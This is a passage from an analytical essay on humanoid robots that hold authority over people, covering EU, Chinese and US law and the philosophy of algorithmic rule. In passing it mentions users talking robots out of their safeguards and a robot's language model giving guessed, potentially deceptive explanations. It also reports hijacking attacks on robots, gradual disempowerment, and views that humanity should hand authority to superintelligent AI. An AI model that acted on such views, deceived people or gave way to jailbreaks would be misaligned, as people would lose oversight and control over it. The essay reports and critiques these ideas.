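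Ana has a more basic problem because the directive does not cover the kind of damage she suffered. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data. A missed flight is a purely financial loss, and three hours in a side room is not an injury. She could claim if the robot had physically injured her or if the experience had made her ill. But the directive does little for people whom a robot harms only by giving a wrong instruction, which is the most likely kind of harm from a robot in authority.

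The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill gaps in the ordinary rules on liability for AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that other claims remain mostly a matter for national law. Even the new product rules need national laws to put them into effect. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted one, and in early December Ireland had not yet published a draft.

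### Suing the border agency

Ana's better claim is probably against the border agency, because its officer held her. The rules vary by country, but claims against public authorities generally differ from product claims in what the victim has to prove and what she can get.

Ana could sue a manufacturer, but she would have to show that the robot was defective. To win a claim against the agency, she would usually have to show that it acted unlawfully or broke a duty it owed her, and a harmful mistake may not be enough. If the law allows officers to hold a traveller briefly while they check a doubtful document, and they checked promptly, a court might find that they acted lawfully and award Ana nothing, even though her permit was valid and the robot was wrong.

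But if she can show that the agency acted unlawfully, she can claim for harm that the product rules leave out. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained in breach of it a right to compensation. Her case might depend on whether those three hours counted as detention, and on whether the officer had legal grounds of his own or was relying only on the robot. It could also help her if the agency failed to do something the law required before it used the robots.

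She might also get a court to declare that the agency acted unlawfully and to order it to correct her file, which the manufacturer could not do. If she flies every month, no longer having her permit listed as expired may be worth more to her than €600.

The agency should not be able to avoid paying by blaming the supplier. Albania's Constitutional Court took this view in the Diella case, when it said officials who use AI keep their legal responsibility. The agency could compensate Ana and then recover the money from the integrator, if its contract allowed. That would be much easier for her than suing a software company she had never heard of.

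### What insurance can't do

Insurance works well if the aim is only to compensate people. The Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some robots, like car insurance, with a fund for uninsured cases. If one in ten of the airport's 730 wrong referrals a year led to a missed flight, at a cost of €1,500 each, the total would be about €110,000, or 1.5 cents for each of the 7.3 million travellers. An insurer could pay Ana within a week without deciding who was at fault, so she would get her money even if Matthias was right that nobody was responsible.

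The low cost would also give the agency little financial reason to fix the robots. An insurer might raise the price after a bad year, but even at ten times the price, insurance might still be cheaper than employing more officers.

The families of the people who died on Flight 447 wanted more than compensation. Bir (2026) reports in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that the 2023 ruling cleared both companies of any crime but accepted that they were civilly liable. The appeal court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the legal maximum, for a total of less than €2,000 per person who died. The head of a victims' association still praised the appeal ruling for placing safety above economic considerations.

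Punishment needs a stronger justification than compensation does, because it condemns whoever is punished. It would be fair to punish a manager at the border agency who had deleted a hundred complaints about the new permits, but not the supervisor who had only six seconds to overrule the robot and failed to do so.

Political accountability is different because a minister may have to explain the robots to parliament, and may lose the job over them, without having known anything about Ana. This is useful when nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake, since parliament can still ask why the robots are in the hall and whether they should stay there.

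Parliament can do this only if it knows what is happening. If an insurer quietly settles each claim, members may never learn that the robots misdirect 730 people a year. Each month, the agency could publish the number of people misdirected and the name of the official who decided to keep the robots running.

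## What does the law allow?

In the EU, China and the United States, the law generally lets a humanoid robot give people information and instructions. The rules are stricter when the robot's software identifies people, assesses them or makes decisions about them. Few of the rules mention robots, and hardly any depend on whether people feel they have to obey.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for a list of "high-risk" uses, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits fully automated decisions about people, and the Machinery Regulation covers physical safety.

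| Degree of authority | Main EU rules | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | AI Act, Article 50: people must know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitor | AI Act, Article 5: bans on some biometric and emotion-reading systems | 2 February 2025 |
| | AI Act: high-risk duties for other such systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Instruct | AI Act: high-risk duties for some software that manages workers | 2 December 2027 |
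| Decide about a person | GDPR, Article 22: limits on solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| | AI Act: high-risk duties in areas such as benefits, jobs and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Enforce | Machinery Regulation: physical safety | 20 January 2027 |
| | National law on who may use force | Varies |

### Telling people that the robot is an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a company that provides an interactive AI system to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

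A robot does not have to announce that it is an AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Most people can see that a wheeled machine with a plastic head is a robot, but they can't see whether an AI or a person is talking through it. At Erenhot, on the Mongolian border, police officers speak through the robot that guards the trains. A traveller who has met that robot might assume that an officer is also speaking through the next one, so a careful company would include an announcement anyway.

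The European Commission thinks one clear notice at the start is usually enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough. Robots that handle complaints, give legal or financial advice or deal with vulnerable people will probably need to repeat the notice, and any robot should tell the truth when someone asks what it is.

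Article 50 has an exception for AI that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, unless the public can use the AI to report a crime. Hangzhou's T2 can connect people to the police, so it might not qualify for the exception if it were used in Europe. The exception may also not cover enforcing helmet rules, because in many countries riding without a helmet is an administrative offence, not a crime.

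The guidelines also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If regulators applied this to a robot in a benefits office, the robot would have to tell a claimant that it was acting for the office. It would not have to tell her whether she had to follow its instructions.

### Watching people

Article 5 of the AI Act bans several kinds of monitoring that a patrol robot could easily do. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the bans cover police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as comparing every passer-by's face with a list. Narrow exceptions allow it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Article 5 also bars employers and schools from using AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

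The ban on biometric identification does not cover a robot that detects missing helmets, because the robot does not need to identify the rider. A software update could change the robot's legal status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that predicts danger at a concert from crowd density. The software is not high-risk if it uses no personal data, but it becomes high-risk if it can also recognise anger.

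The robots in Shenzhen's Bantian area, which are supposed to detect suspicious behaviour, would be harder to classify under the EU AI Act because their status would depend on what counts as suspicious. Police software that assesses the risk of a particular person committing a crime is high-risk, and Article 5 bans it if the assessment relies only on profiling or personality traits. Software that reports an unattended bag would not fall into either category.

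### How a law on messages could turn robots into monitors

A law can also lead to a robot monitoring people when nobody planned for it to. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material online. The proposal, which critics nicknamed Chat Control, would have let authorities order messaging services to scan users' communications, including encrypted ones. In December 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, dropped compulsory scanning from its version but kept a duty for companies to assess and reduce the risk of abuse.

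Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* that the proposal could cover robots even though its text never mentions them. The proposal borrows a broad definition from telecoms law, under which a communication service is anything that lets people exchange information directly over a network, unless this is only a minor feature of another service. A telepresence robot's main purpose is to let people talk to each other, and it carries a distant person's voice and often their face. More than 1,600 AV1s, telepresence robots that sit in class for children who can't go to school, were in use across Europe by December 2021.

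The proposal applies only to services offered to the public, but Akalin and Giaretta argue that any robot that customers can buy on the same general terms would qualify. A robot that is not a communication service could still come under separate rules for companies that store users' information, for example if a patient records a video message for her carer and the robot saves it online.

The companies would then have to assess the risk that remained after they had taken precautions. This risk can never be zero, because no detection software catches everything. Akalin and Giaretta therefore expect companies to keep adding monitoring to show that they are complying, although the Council's version calls it voluntary. They also warn that these monitoring tools would give attackers a way in.

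Their reading of the definition is convincing for telepresence robots but weaker for a robot that holds conversations by itself, since the definition concerns communication between people. Their prediction about companies is also less certain, because a manufacturer of classroom robots could decide that scanning children's lessons would drive away too many customers. They present their argument as a warning rather than a forecast, and they wrote it before negotiators had agreed on a final text.

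If they are right, a robot that a school bought to help a sick child attend lessons would end up watching the child and everyone else in the room. Its degree of authority would rise from none to monitoring, even though the school never decided to give it any authority.

### Giving orders

The AI Act has no general rule about robots that tell people what to do. In the workplace, whether a robot's software is high-risk depends partly on how it chooses the orders it gives. Reading out a rota written by a human manager does not make a warehouse robot's software high-risk, but assigning tasks according to each worker's behaviour or personal traits does. Software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance is also high-risk.

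The draft guidelines list five high-risk uses by the police: assessing who might become a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing who might offend, and profiling people during criminal investigations. Telling a cyclist to put on a helmet is not on the list, and the European Commission would exclude administrative offences from the police category.

A country can't settle whether that exclusion applies just by calling an offence administrative. Courts also consider the nature of the offence and how severe the penalty could be. In 1984, in *Öztürk v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights treated a minor traffic offence as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, although German law did not. But even if a European court took the same view of a missing helmet, a robot that only gave reminders would not be doing any of the five things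 on the list.

A robot that directs cars might be high-risk for a different reason. The Act covers safety components used to manage road traffic, and under a 2026 amendment these include any component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. A robot that could malfunction and direct two lines of cars into each other would surely meet that test. But the T2's gestures only repeat the traffic lights, so its maker could argue that drivers would be safe without it.

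### Making decisions about people

The AI Act's high-risk duties matter most at the fourth degree of authority. They apply to software intended to judge whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, or decide on hiring, promotion and dismissal. Companies will have to manage the risks, test the software's accuracy, document how it works and keep logs.

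Adding a person who approves each decision does not remove these duties. The European Commission explains in the draft that a system's classification depends on its intended use, regardless of human involvement. Splitting up the software does not remove the duties either. If a robot at the front desk interviews claimants and a program in the back office scores their answers, the two count as one high-risk system when their joint output influences the decision.

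Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor, so the border agency in the last section would have to show that one person could oversee 12 robots effectively.

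Ana, the traveller in that example, might not benefit from any of this. The high-risk migration uses include software that recognises or identifies people, except when it verifies travel documents. If a court treated a residence permit as a travel document, the robot that misread hers might not be high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions by any computer, including one in a robot body. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing support would count. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, so a government can automate benefits decisions if parliament passes such a law. A separate directive sets a similar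 rule for police work.

Having an official sign every decision without reading it may not be enough to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By the same reasoning, a robot's recommendation to refuse a claim could count as the decision if officials nearly always followed it. Someone would have to prove that they did, which is hard without figures on how often officials disagreed with the robot.

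### Using force

Whether a robot may block a door or hold someone's arm depends mostly on national law about police officers and security guards. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, covers whether the robot does so safely. It requires an emergency stop on most machines.

The regulation also contains a rule that suits humanoids, covering machines with some autonomy and software that changes its own behaviour. Where relevant, these machines must respond to people appropriately, including through words, gestures or facial expressions, and must communicate to operators what they are about to do and why. Operators are the people who run or maintain the machine, so the rule does not require a robot to explain its plans to a pedestrian in front of it, although she has at least as much reason to want to know.

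The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Without this change, robots whose AI is high-risk because of physical safety would have come directly under the Act. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that the change exempts machinery from the Act's technical requirements to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a robot will have to be safe as a machine, but its maker won't have to meet detailed requirements for the AI that controls its safety functions.

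This change seems to cover only risks that come from the robot being a machine. If the same robot evaluated benefits claims, its software would still be high-risk because of that use, for which the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

### Why the EU postponed its rules

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for uses such as policing and benefits by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, now start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules.

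EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission reopened the law before some of its most important provisions applied, instead of providing guidance and money for enforcement. The lawmakers' concern about the standards was reasonable, since a small company can hardly follow an unpublished standard. But EDRi's complaint is also fair, because the people the duties were meant to protect lost 16 months of protection through delays they did not cause.

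A second provision could matter more than the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. A robot supervisor first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to warehouses in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule also gives companies a reason to put off major improvements, because a significant design change would trigger all the duties at once.

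### Chinese standards and rules

China released a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI in Beijing on 28 February 2026. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the system sets priorities for technical standards in six areas but does not require companies to report regularly where they use robots or how this affects workers. Nothing in Liu's description suggests that the system settles what a robot may order people to do.

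In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. They would cover publicly available products and services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The draft's wording applies to products as well as online services, so it would probably cover UBTech's U1, a companion robot marketed as offering unconditional love. It probably wouldn't cover a T2 telling a cyclist to move back behind the stop line, because the T2 has a human-like manner but offers no emotional interaction. The final wording could have changed which robots are covered, but rules of this kind are meant to stop people from becoming too attached to machines, which is rarely the problem with traffic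 robots.

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in force since 2021, is older but more relevant to Hangzhou. It sets conditions for penalties based on electronic monitoring. Officials must check the records before they can serve as evidence, and the authorities must mark the equipment clearly and announce where it is. If this applies to the files that the T2 sends to the warning centre, an officer already has a legal duty to review each one before anyone receives a penalty. The duty to announce locations is harder to apply to a robot that moves, but the police could publish the positions it moves between.

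### The American ban on foreign robots

The main American measure on humanoids restricts them by where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment it considers a threat to national security. New models of listed equipment generally can't get the approval they need for import, marketing or sale.

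The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives two grounds, both from a government security panel: that other countries could disrupt the supply of robots and parts, and that someone could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

The security panel had evidence for the second ground. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes research in which attackers could take complete control of several robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. The attack could spread from one robot to others nearby over Bluetooth. In another case, a researcher could have accessed the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots.

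ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) identifies China as the main target, though the rule names no country. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it meets the government's "Buy American" standard, which broadly requires manufacture in the United States and mostly American components. The rule covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), can sense their surroundings and connect to a network. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* reports that the rule therefore includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers.

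The rule also has large exceptions. Shops can keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised, people can keep the robots they own, and the Department of War can exempt new models. Sales to federal agencies are unaffected, according to an FCC fact sheet. So the rule would not stop a federal agency from using a new Chinese humanoid to direct travellers, although other rules might.

The security argument is stronger for robots with authority than for vacuum cleaners. Someone who hijacks a police robot can use its authority as well as its cameras, and could send a crowd the wrong way. But an American-made robot can be hacked too, and the ban does not limit what such a robot may tell people to do.

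### No Robot Bosses

In 2023, US Senators Bob Casey and Brian Schatz introduced the No Robot Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems for employment decisions. Congress did not pass it. The bill was about software, so it would have covered a robot supervisor only because of the software the robot ran.

California came closer in 2025, when its legislature passed a similar bill, SB 7, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used to make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying it was too broad and would impose notice requirements even for harmless tools.

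Two sets of California regulations partly overlap with SB 7. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights rules have made clear that the ban on discrimination at work also applies to automated decisions. From January 2027, its privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people before using technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal. Neither guarantees that a human will make the final decision to dismiss someone, which was the most important protection in SB 7.

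Newsom's objection has some force against the notice requirement, since a rule that treats a scheduling spreadsheet like a robot that fires people will produce many pointless notices. But it doesn't apply to the ban on purely automated dismissals, which was narrow. An employer could have complied by having a manager look at the case.

### Does the law lag behind the robots?

Liu, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argues that the biggest risk from the technology is that companies will deploy it faster than governments can respond. Governments are slow to see where robots are working and what they do (observational lag), slow to change their rules and institutions (institutional lag), and slow to help the people who lose out (distributive lag). Liu is writing mainly about jobs and accepts that there is little direct evidence so far about how widely companies use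 these robots.

Liu also accepts that some law applies despite the lag, and the rules on authority support this. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions and China's rules on monitoring evidence were in force years before robots appeared at Hangzhou's junctions. The EU's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI already covers humanoids. The American ban took effect one day after the security panel sent its findings to the FCC, so a government can move quickly when it sees a threat to national security.

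The claim of a lag fits the EU's high-risk duties much better, because a robot that evaluates benefits claims could be at work for more than a year before those duties start. Observational lag is real too, since nobody outside Hangzhou's police knows how many penalties have followed from the robots' files. For workplaces, Liu proposes that large users report each system and its software version, location, tasks and hours of work. Governments could add to that list each robot's degree of authority and how often a human reversed its actions.

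Some gaps will remain after every law has taken effect. Suppose a benefits office buys a humanoid to help visitors find the right desk. A woman tells it she has come about housing support and describes her situation. The robot says, "People in your position don't usually qualify. I'd come back next year." She takes this as an official answer and goes home.

No European rule clearly helps her. Article 50 of the AI Act entitles her to know that she was talking to an AI, but she could already see that. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but the robot was only chatting. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions, but she never made a claim, so there was no refusal to appeal against. The AI Act's high-risk duties for public benefits apply to software intended to evaluate whether people qualify, but the maker intended this robot to give directions. A regulator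 could argue that the robot was evaluating claims in practice, but it would first have to learn of the conversation.

She would also have no appeal if a human clerk made the same mistake. But she could complain about the clerk by name, and the clerk would probably not say the same thing to 40 people a day in every branch.

A law could close most of this gap by requiring a robot in a public office to make clear whether what it says is binding. At the end of each conversation, the robot could print a slip that records what it told the visitor, names the official responsible, and states that only a written decision can refuse a claim. The office could also send staff posing as claimants once a month to see how many of them the robot talks out of applying.

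## Should a machine have authority over people even if it works well?

Good results alone do not give a machine the right to rule people. They are a strong reason to let it make some decisions, as long as the people affected can find out why it made a decision, ask someone to reconsider that decision, and remove the machine from the role.

Suppose a city puts a humanoid robot in its housing office to decide who qualifies for housing support. Forty officials used to decide 10,000 claims a year and got 500 wrong. The robot gets 200 wrong. It has never hurt anyone, it complies with the law, and the city's insurer pays people who lose money through the robot's mistakes. Most practical objections to robots in authority do not apply to this one.

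### The case for the robot

With the machine deciding instead of officials, 300 fewer people get a wrong decision each year. Anyone who wants the officials back has to explain why the city should again deny some of those people support they are entitled to, or pay others who don't qualify.

Some of the gain probably comes from consistency. Two officials can read the same tenancy agreement and disagree, and one official may read the last claim on Friday less carefully than the first on Monday, while the robot doesn't get tired. The robot also has no relatives on the waiting list to favor, and Diella was supposed to have a similar advantage in Albania. However, the people who write the robot's instructions may have relatives on the list.

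The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that limiting officials' discretion can protect minorities, because officials with discretion can discriminate without noticing. He suspects that some of the unease about automated decisions comes from privileged people who could rely on human officials being biased in their favour. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't show that their objections are wrong.

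A lower total number of mistakes can also hide unfairness. The officials' 500 mistakes were probably spread over many kinds of claimant, because each official had different blind spots, while the robot's 200 could all affect people who take in lodgers. The city would have to check who was affected before calling the robot fairer.

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) goes much further and defends letting AI set policy as well as apply it. A technocracy is rule by technical experts, and Sætra considers replacing the experts with AI. He argues that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values and adopt those that do best. If AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies in some complex areas, he argues, it should have the power to do so there.

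Sætra imagines a box of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and produces policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks the usual political objections do not rule out using such a system, provided that people can control it, have a backup and keep deciding society's goals. He calls the defence shallow and says that until AI is that good, readers can consider the paper null and void.

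Sætra expects such a system to revive democracy because people could argue about values without mastering tax policy. His example of public involvement is WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The algorithm made the service more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer.

The weak point in Sætra's argument is his division between goals and means. Suppose the city council tells the housing robot to give the next empty flat to whoever needs it most. A family of four lives in a damp room, and a man with a heart condition sleeps in his car. Unless the council has already made the hard decision of how to rank damp, overcrowding and illness, the robot makes it. Sætra acknowledges that technical issues are also political, but this damages his argument more than he allows.

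It is also harder to say that a machine "works well" when it chooses who gets the flat. An error rate of 2% makes sense for checking whether someone's income is below the limit, because there is an agreed right answer, but nobody can calculate an error rate for choosing between the family and the man in the car.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher grants that algorithms often produce better results but argues that they can still make government less legitimate. His concern about algocracy, or rule shaped by algorithms, is opacity, meaning that people cannot understand how the system reaches its decisions. He is not concerned here with privacy or machines seizing power.

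His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens legitimate decision-making.

Danaher adapted this argument from David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by the people who know best. If results alone made a government legitimate, we would have to give power to whoever got the best results. Estlund rejects this because rulers owe people reasons they can understand.

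Someone who thinks only results matter will reject the first premise. Danaher replies that such a person might have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. His own view, that procedures and results both matter, is more plausible. But it implies that a large enough improvement in results could justify some loss of understanding, and Danaher accepts that there is a trade-off.

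Danaher argues that knowing a system's general purpose is not enough, because equal citizens should be able to scrutinise the factors it uses. They don't need every detail, but a housing claimant should be told more than "the software identifies people in need". She should be able to learn that it counts income, household size and savings, and where the limits are.

Most claimants have never read the housing rules that human officials apply, but they can take a refusal letter to a lawyer or a tenants' group. Perhaps it is enough if someone independent can understand the decision and argue about it for the claimant. Danaher says in a footnote that a system only trained specialists can interpret is not good enough for politics, but that standard would also make a good deal of tax law illegitimate.

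One reply to the second premise is that human bureaucracies are opaque too. Officials can hide the real reason for a refusal behind a respectable one, or not know the real reason themselves. Danaher concedes that human experts may know more than they can explain. Software is easier to examine in one respect, because an inspector can run 1,000 claims through it twice, changing only the surname, and see whether any answer changes, whereas an official who knew about the test would take more care than usual.

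Danaher gives three reasons why understandable systems are hard to build in practice. Companies and governments keep their software secret, machine learning produces rules that its programmers may be unable to explain, and each new program depends on many others. Secrecy is a political choice, since a city can refuse to buy software it isn't allowed to publish. A housing office also doesn't need machine learning to compare someone's income with a limit.

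The second premise is therefore true of many systems, but not of a simple program that applies published rules. It is most convincing for very complex systems, which are also the most likely to do much better than people. Sætra's box is the extreme case, since it produces excellent results and no explanation. Danaher does not want to dismantle such systems, because he thinks their benefits are real, but he doubts that any single remedy, such as human review, would restore what people lose.

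### A decision-maker who can be moved by reasons

Suppose Marta misses the deadline for her claim because her son is in hospital. The rules make no exception, so the robot correctly refuses the claim. A human official might realise that whoever set the deadline never thought of a case like hers. Even if the official also refused, Marta would have put her case to someone who knows how it feels to fear losing a home.

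Sætra discusses a general version of this objection, that computers lack the compassion and wisdom needed for decisions about people's lives. He replies that the objection would also rule out self-driving cars and software that helps decide who gets bail. But many people who make the objection would gladly get rid of the bail software. He also points out that a machine without morals cannot be corrupted, and that we don't test politicians for morality before giving them power. Voters often care about a candidate's character, though.

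A better reply is that we often don't want officials to be moved. An official who makes exceptions for eloquent claimants is unfair to shy ones. A robot with a language model can also respond to reasons in some sense. It could ask Marta for the hospital letter and recommend an exception. People dispute whether it would understand her, but she might keep her home either way. The danger is that it would also respond to bad reasons, as robots already do when users talk them out of their safeguards.

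Marta needs a person who will listen to her and has the power to make an exception. The city can address her complaint this way without having a human decide all 10,000 claims. If 3% of claimants asked for an hour with such a person, that would take 300 hours a year, or about eight weeks' work for one official, which the city can afford because it has just replaced 40 officials.

### Who controls the robot?

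With the robot, a mayor who wants to keep a rival's supporters out of public housing needs help only from the person who can edit its rules. Before, the mayor would have needed help from many of the 40 officials. Some would have refused, and one might have called a journalist.

Danaher considers the objection that the real threat is the people behind an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. He answers that complex systems can become too hard for even their designers to understand, and that rule by a small group of designers would not be reassuring either. On a much larger scale, Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very serious one.

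Human officials have carried out plenty of unjust orders, so a large staff does not guarantee protection against abuse. Software can make abuse easier to prove, because it can keep an exact record of who changed which rule. The city could publish every version of the rules and require several people to approve each change.

Those measures work well if courts and newspapers can punish a mayor who ignores them, but they do little good where the mayor controls the courts. Unfortunately, an incorruptible robot official is most attractive in the places where the people who control it are hardest to restrain.

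### Can people take the job back?

If the robot turns out badly, the city can switch it off, but someone else then has to decide the claims. Suppose the city keeps its 40 officials on other work, hires no new ones, and loses 10% of those remaining each year. After ten years, 14 are left, and none of them has decided a claim in that time.

Danaher describes a similar dependence in Amazon's warehouses. Staff might once have shelved books together. Under the newer method, known as chaotic storage, software assigns each item to any free space and records the location, so books may sit next to saucepans. This method wastes less and moves stock faster, but workers need the software to find anything.

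Some researchers fear this could happen to a whole society. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over work and decisions step by step while people's skills and judgement decline. No single step has to look dangerous, and people may end up merely approving what the machines propose.

People often give up skills without regret, such as navigating by the stars, but they need the skill of making housing decisions to judge whether the robot is still making them well. If nobody in the city knows how to assess a claim, nobody will notice when the robot's error rate rises from 2% to 6%.

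The city could keep its officials in practice by having them decide 1,000 claims a year. At the old error rates, they would make 50 mistakes where the robot would make 20, so staying able to replace the robot would mean 30 more wrong decisions a year. Alternatively, the officials could decide the claims as practice, without seeing the robot's answers, while the robot's decisions took effect. This would cost only their salaries, and the city would know to check the claims on which they and the robot disagreed.

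### Does a human face make authority easier to contest?

People who struggle with official letters may find it much easier to ask a robot "Why did you turn me down?" than to write an appeal. If the robot can explain the rule, correct a wrong date of birth and file the appeal on the spot, its human manner helps them challenge the decision.

But the same manner can make her give up. If a robot nods and says it understands how upsetting this must be, she may feel heard even though nobody with any power has heard her. The friendly voice may also come from a language model that played no part in the decision, so its explanation could be a guess. That would be deceptive even if nobody intended it to be. The Taiwanese museum experiment also gave very weak evidence that a chatty robot can win more compliance while seeming to have less authority.

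I expect a human face to make authority easier to accept in most cases, but easier to contest only if the robot can start an appeal. The city could test this by randomly assigning claimants to hear the decision from the robot, a plain screen or a letter. Officials would later recheck the refusals to identify those that were wrong. If 40% of wrongly refused people appealed after a letter but only 25% after talking to the robot, fewer mistakes would be coming to light because of the robot's manner.

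### Do people want AI in government?

In 2021 Spain's IE University published a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they felt about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, with the highest support in Spain, at 66%. In the UK, 69% were against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against.

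These figures are weaker evidence for robot rulers than the headlines suggested. With about 250 people per country on average, each national result could easily be wrong by six percentage points. The question also combined two ideas, one of which, having fewer politicians, is popular by itself. The university could have separated them by asking half of the sample only about cutting seats. In 2019, it surveyed Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only about a quarter were in favour.

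Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so few respondents had held a long conversation with an AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that more recent American polling found broad support for greater oversight. But this polling measured a different attitude, since someone could want strict oversight of AI and still prefer an AI to their member of parliament.

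Even a clear majority vote would not settle whether a machine should have authority over people. Voters can give a government authority over people who voted against it partly because those people can help remove it at the next election. A vote to install an AI permanently would take that chance away from everyone, including supporters who later changed their minds.

### The dispute among AI companies

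In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a far larger transfer of authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, says that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. Their reasoning resembles Sætra's. They think that once AI is clearly better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control is irrational, or even unethical.

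Some people would go further than Sætra and let the AI choose the goals too. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander saying that he would rather let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, which is Danaher's first premise applied to the whole species.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts, he would not trade self-determination for efficiency. He therefore agrees with Danaher that good results are not enough to settle who should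 govern.

Amodei distinguishes governing from doing a particular task end to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks more automation is often desirable for such tasks. This is close to the difference between authority and autonomy, and he is right that people confuse the two. But some tasks consist of exercising authority. When the housing robot decides a claim, it completes a task and also governs the claimant. The same would be true of the AI research leaders that Amodei predicted in 2024, which, according to Mills, he said would be "ordering humans" around. Amodei does not say in his post whether such cases count as governing or as doing a task.

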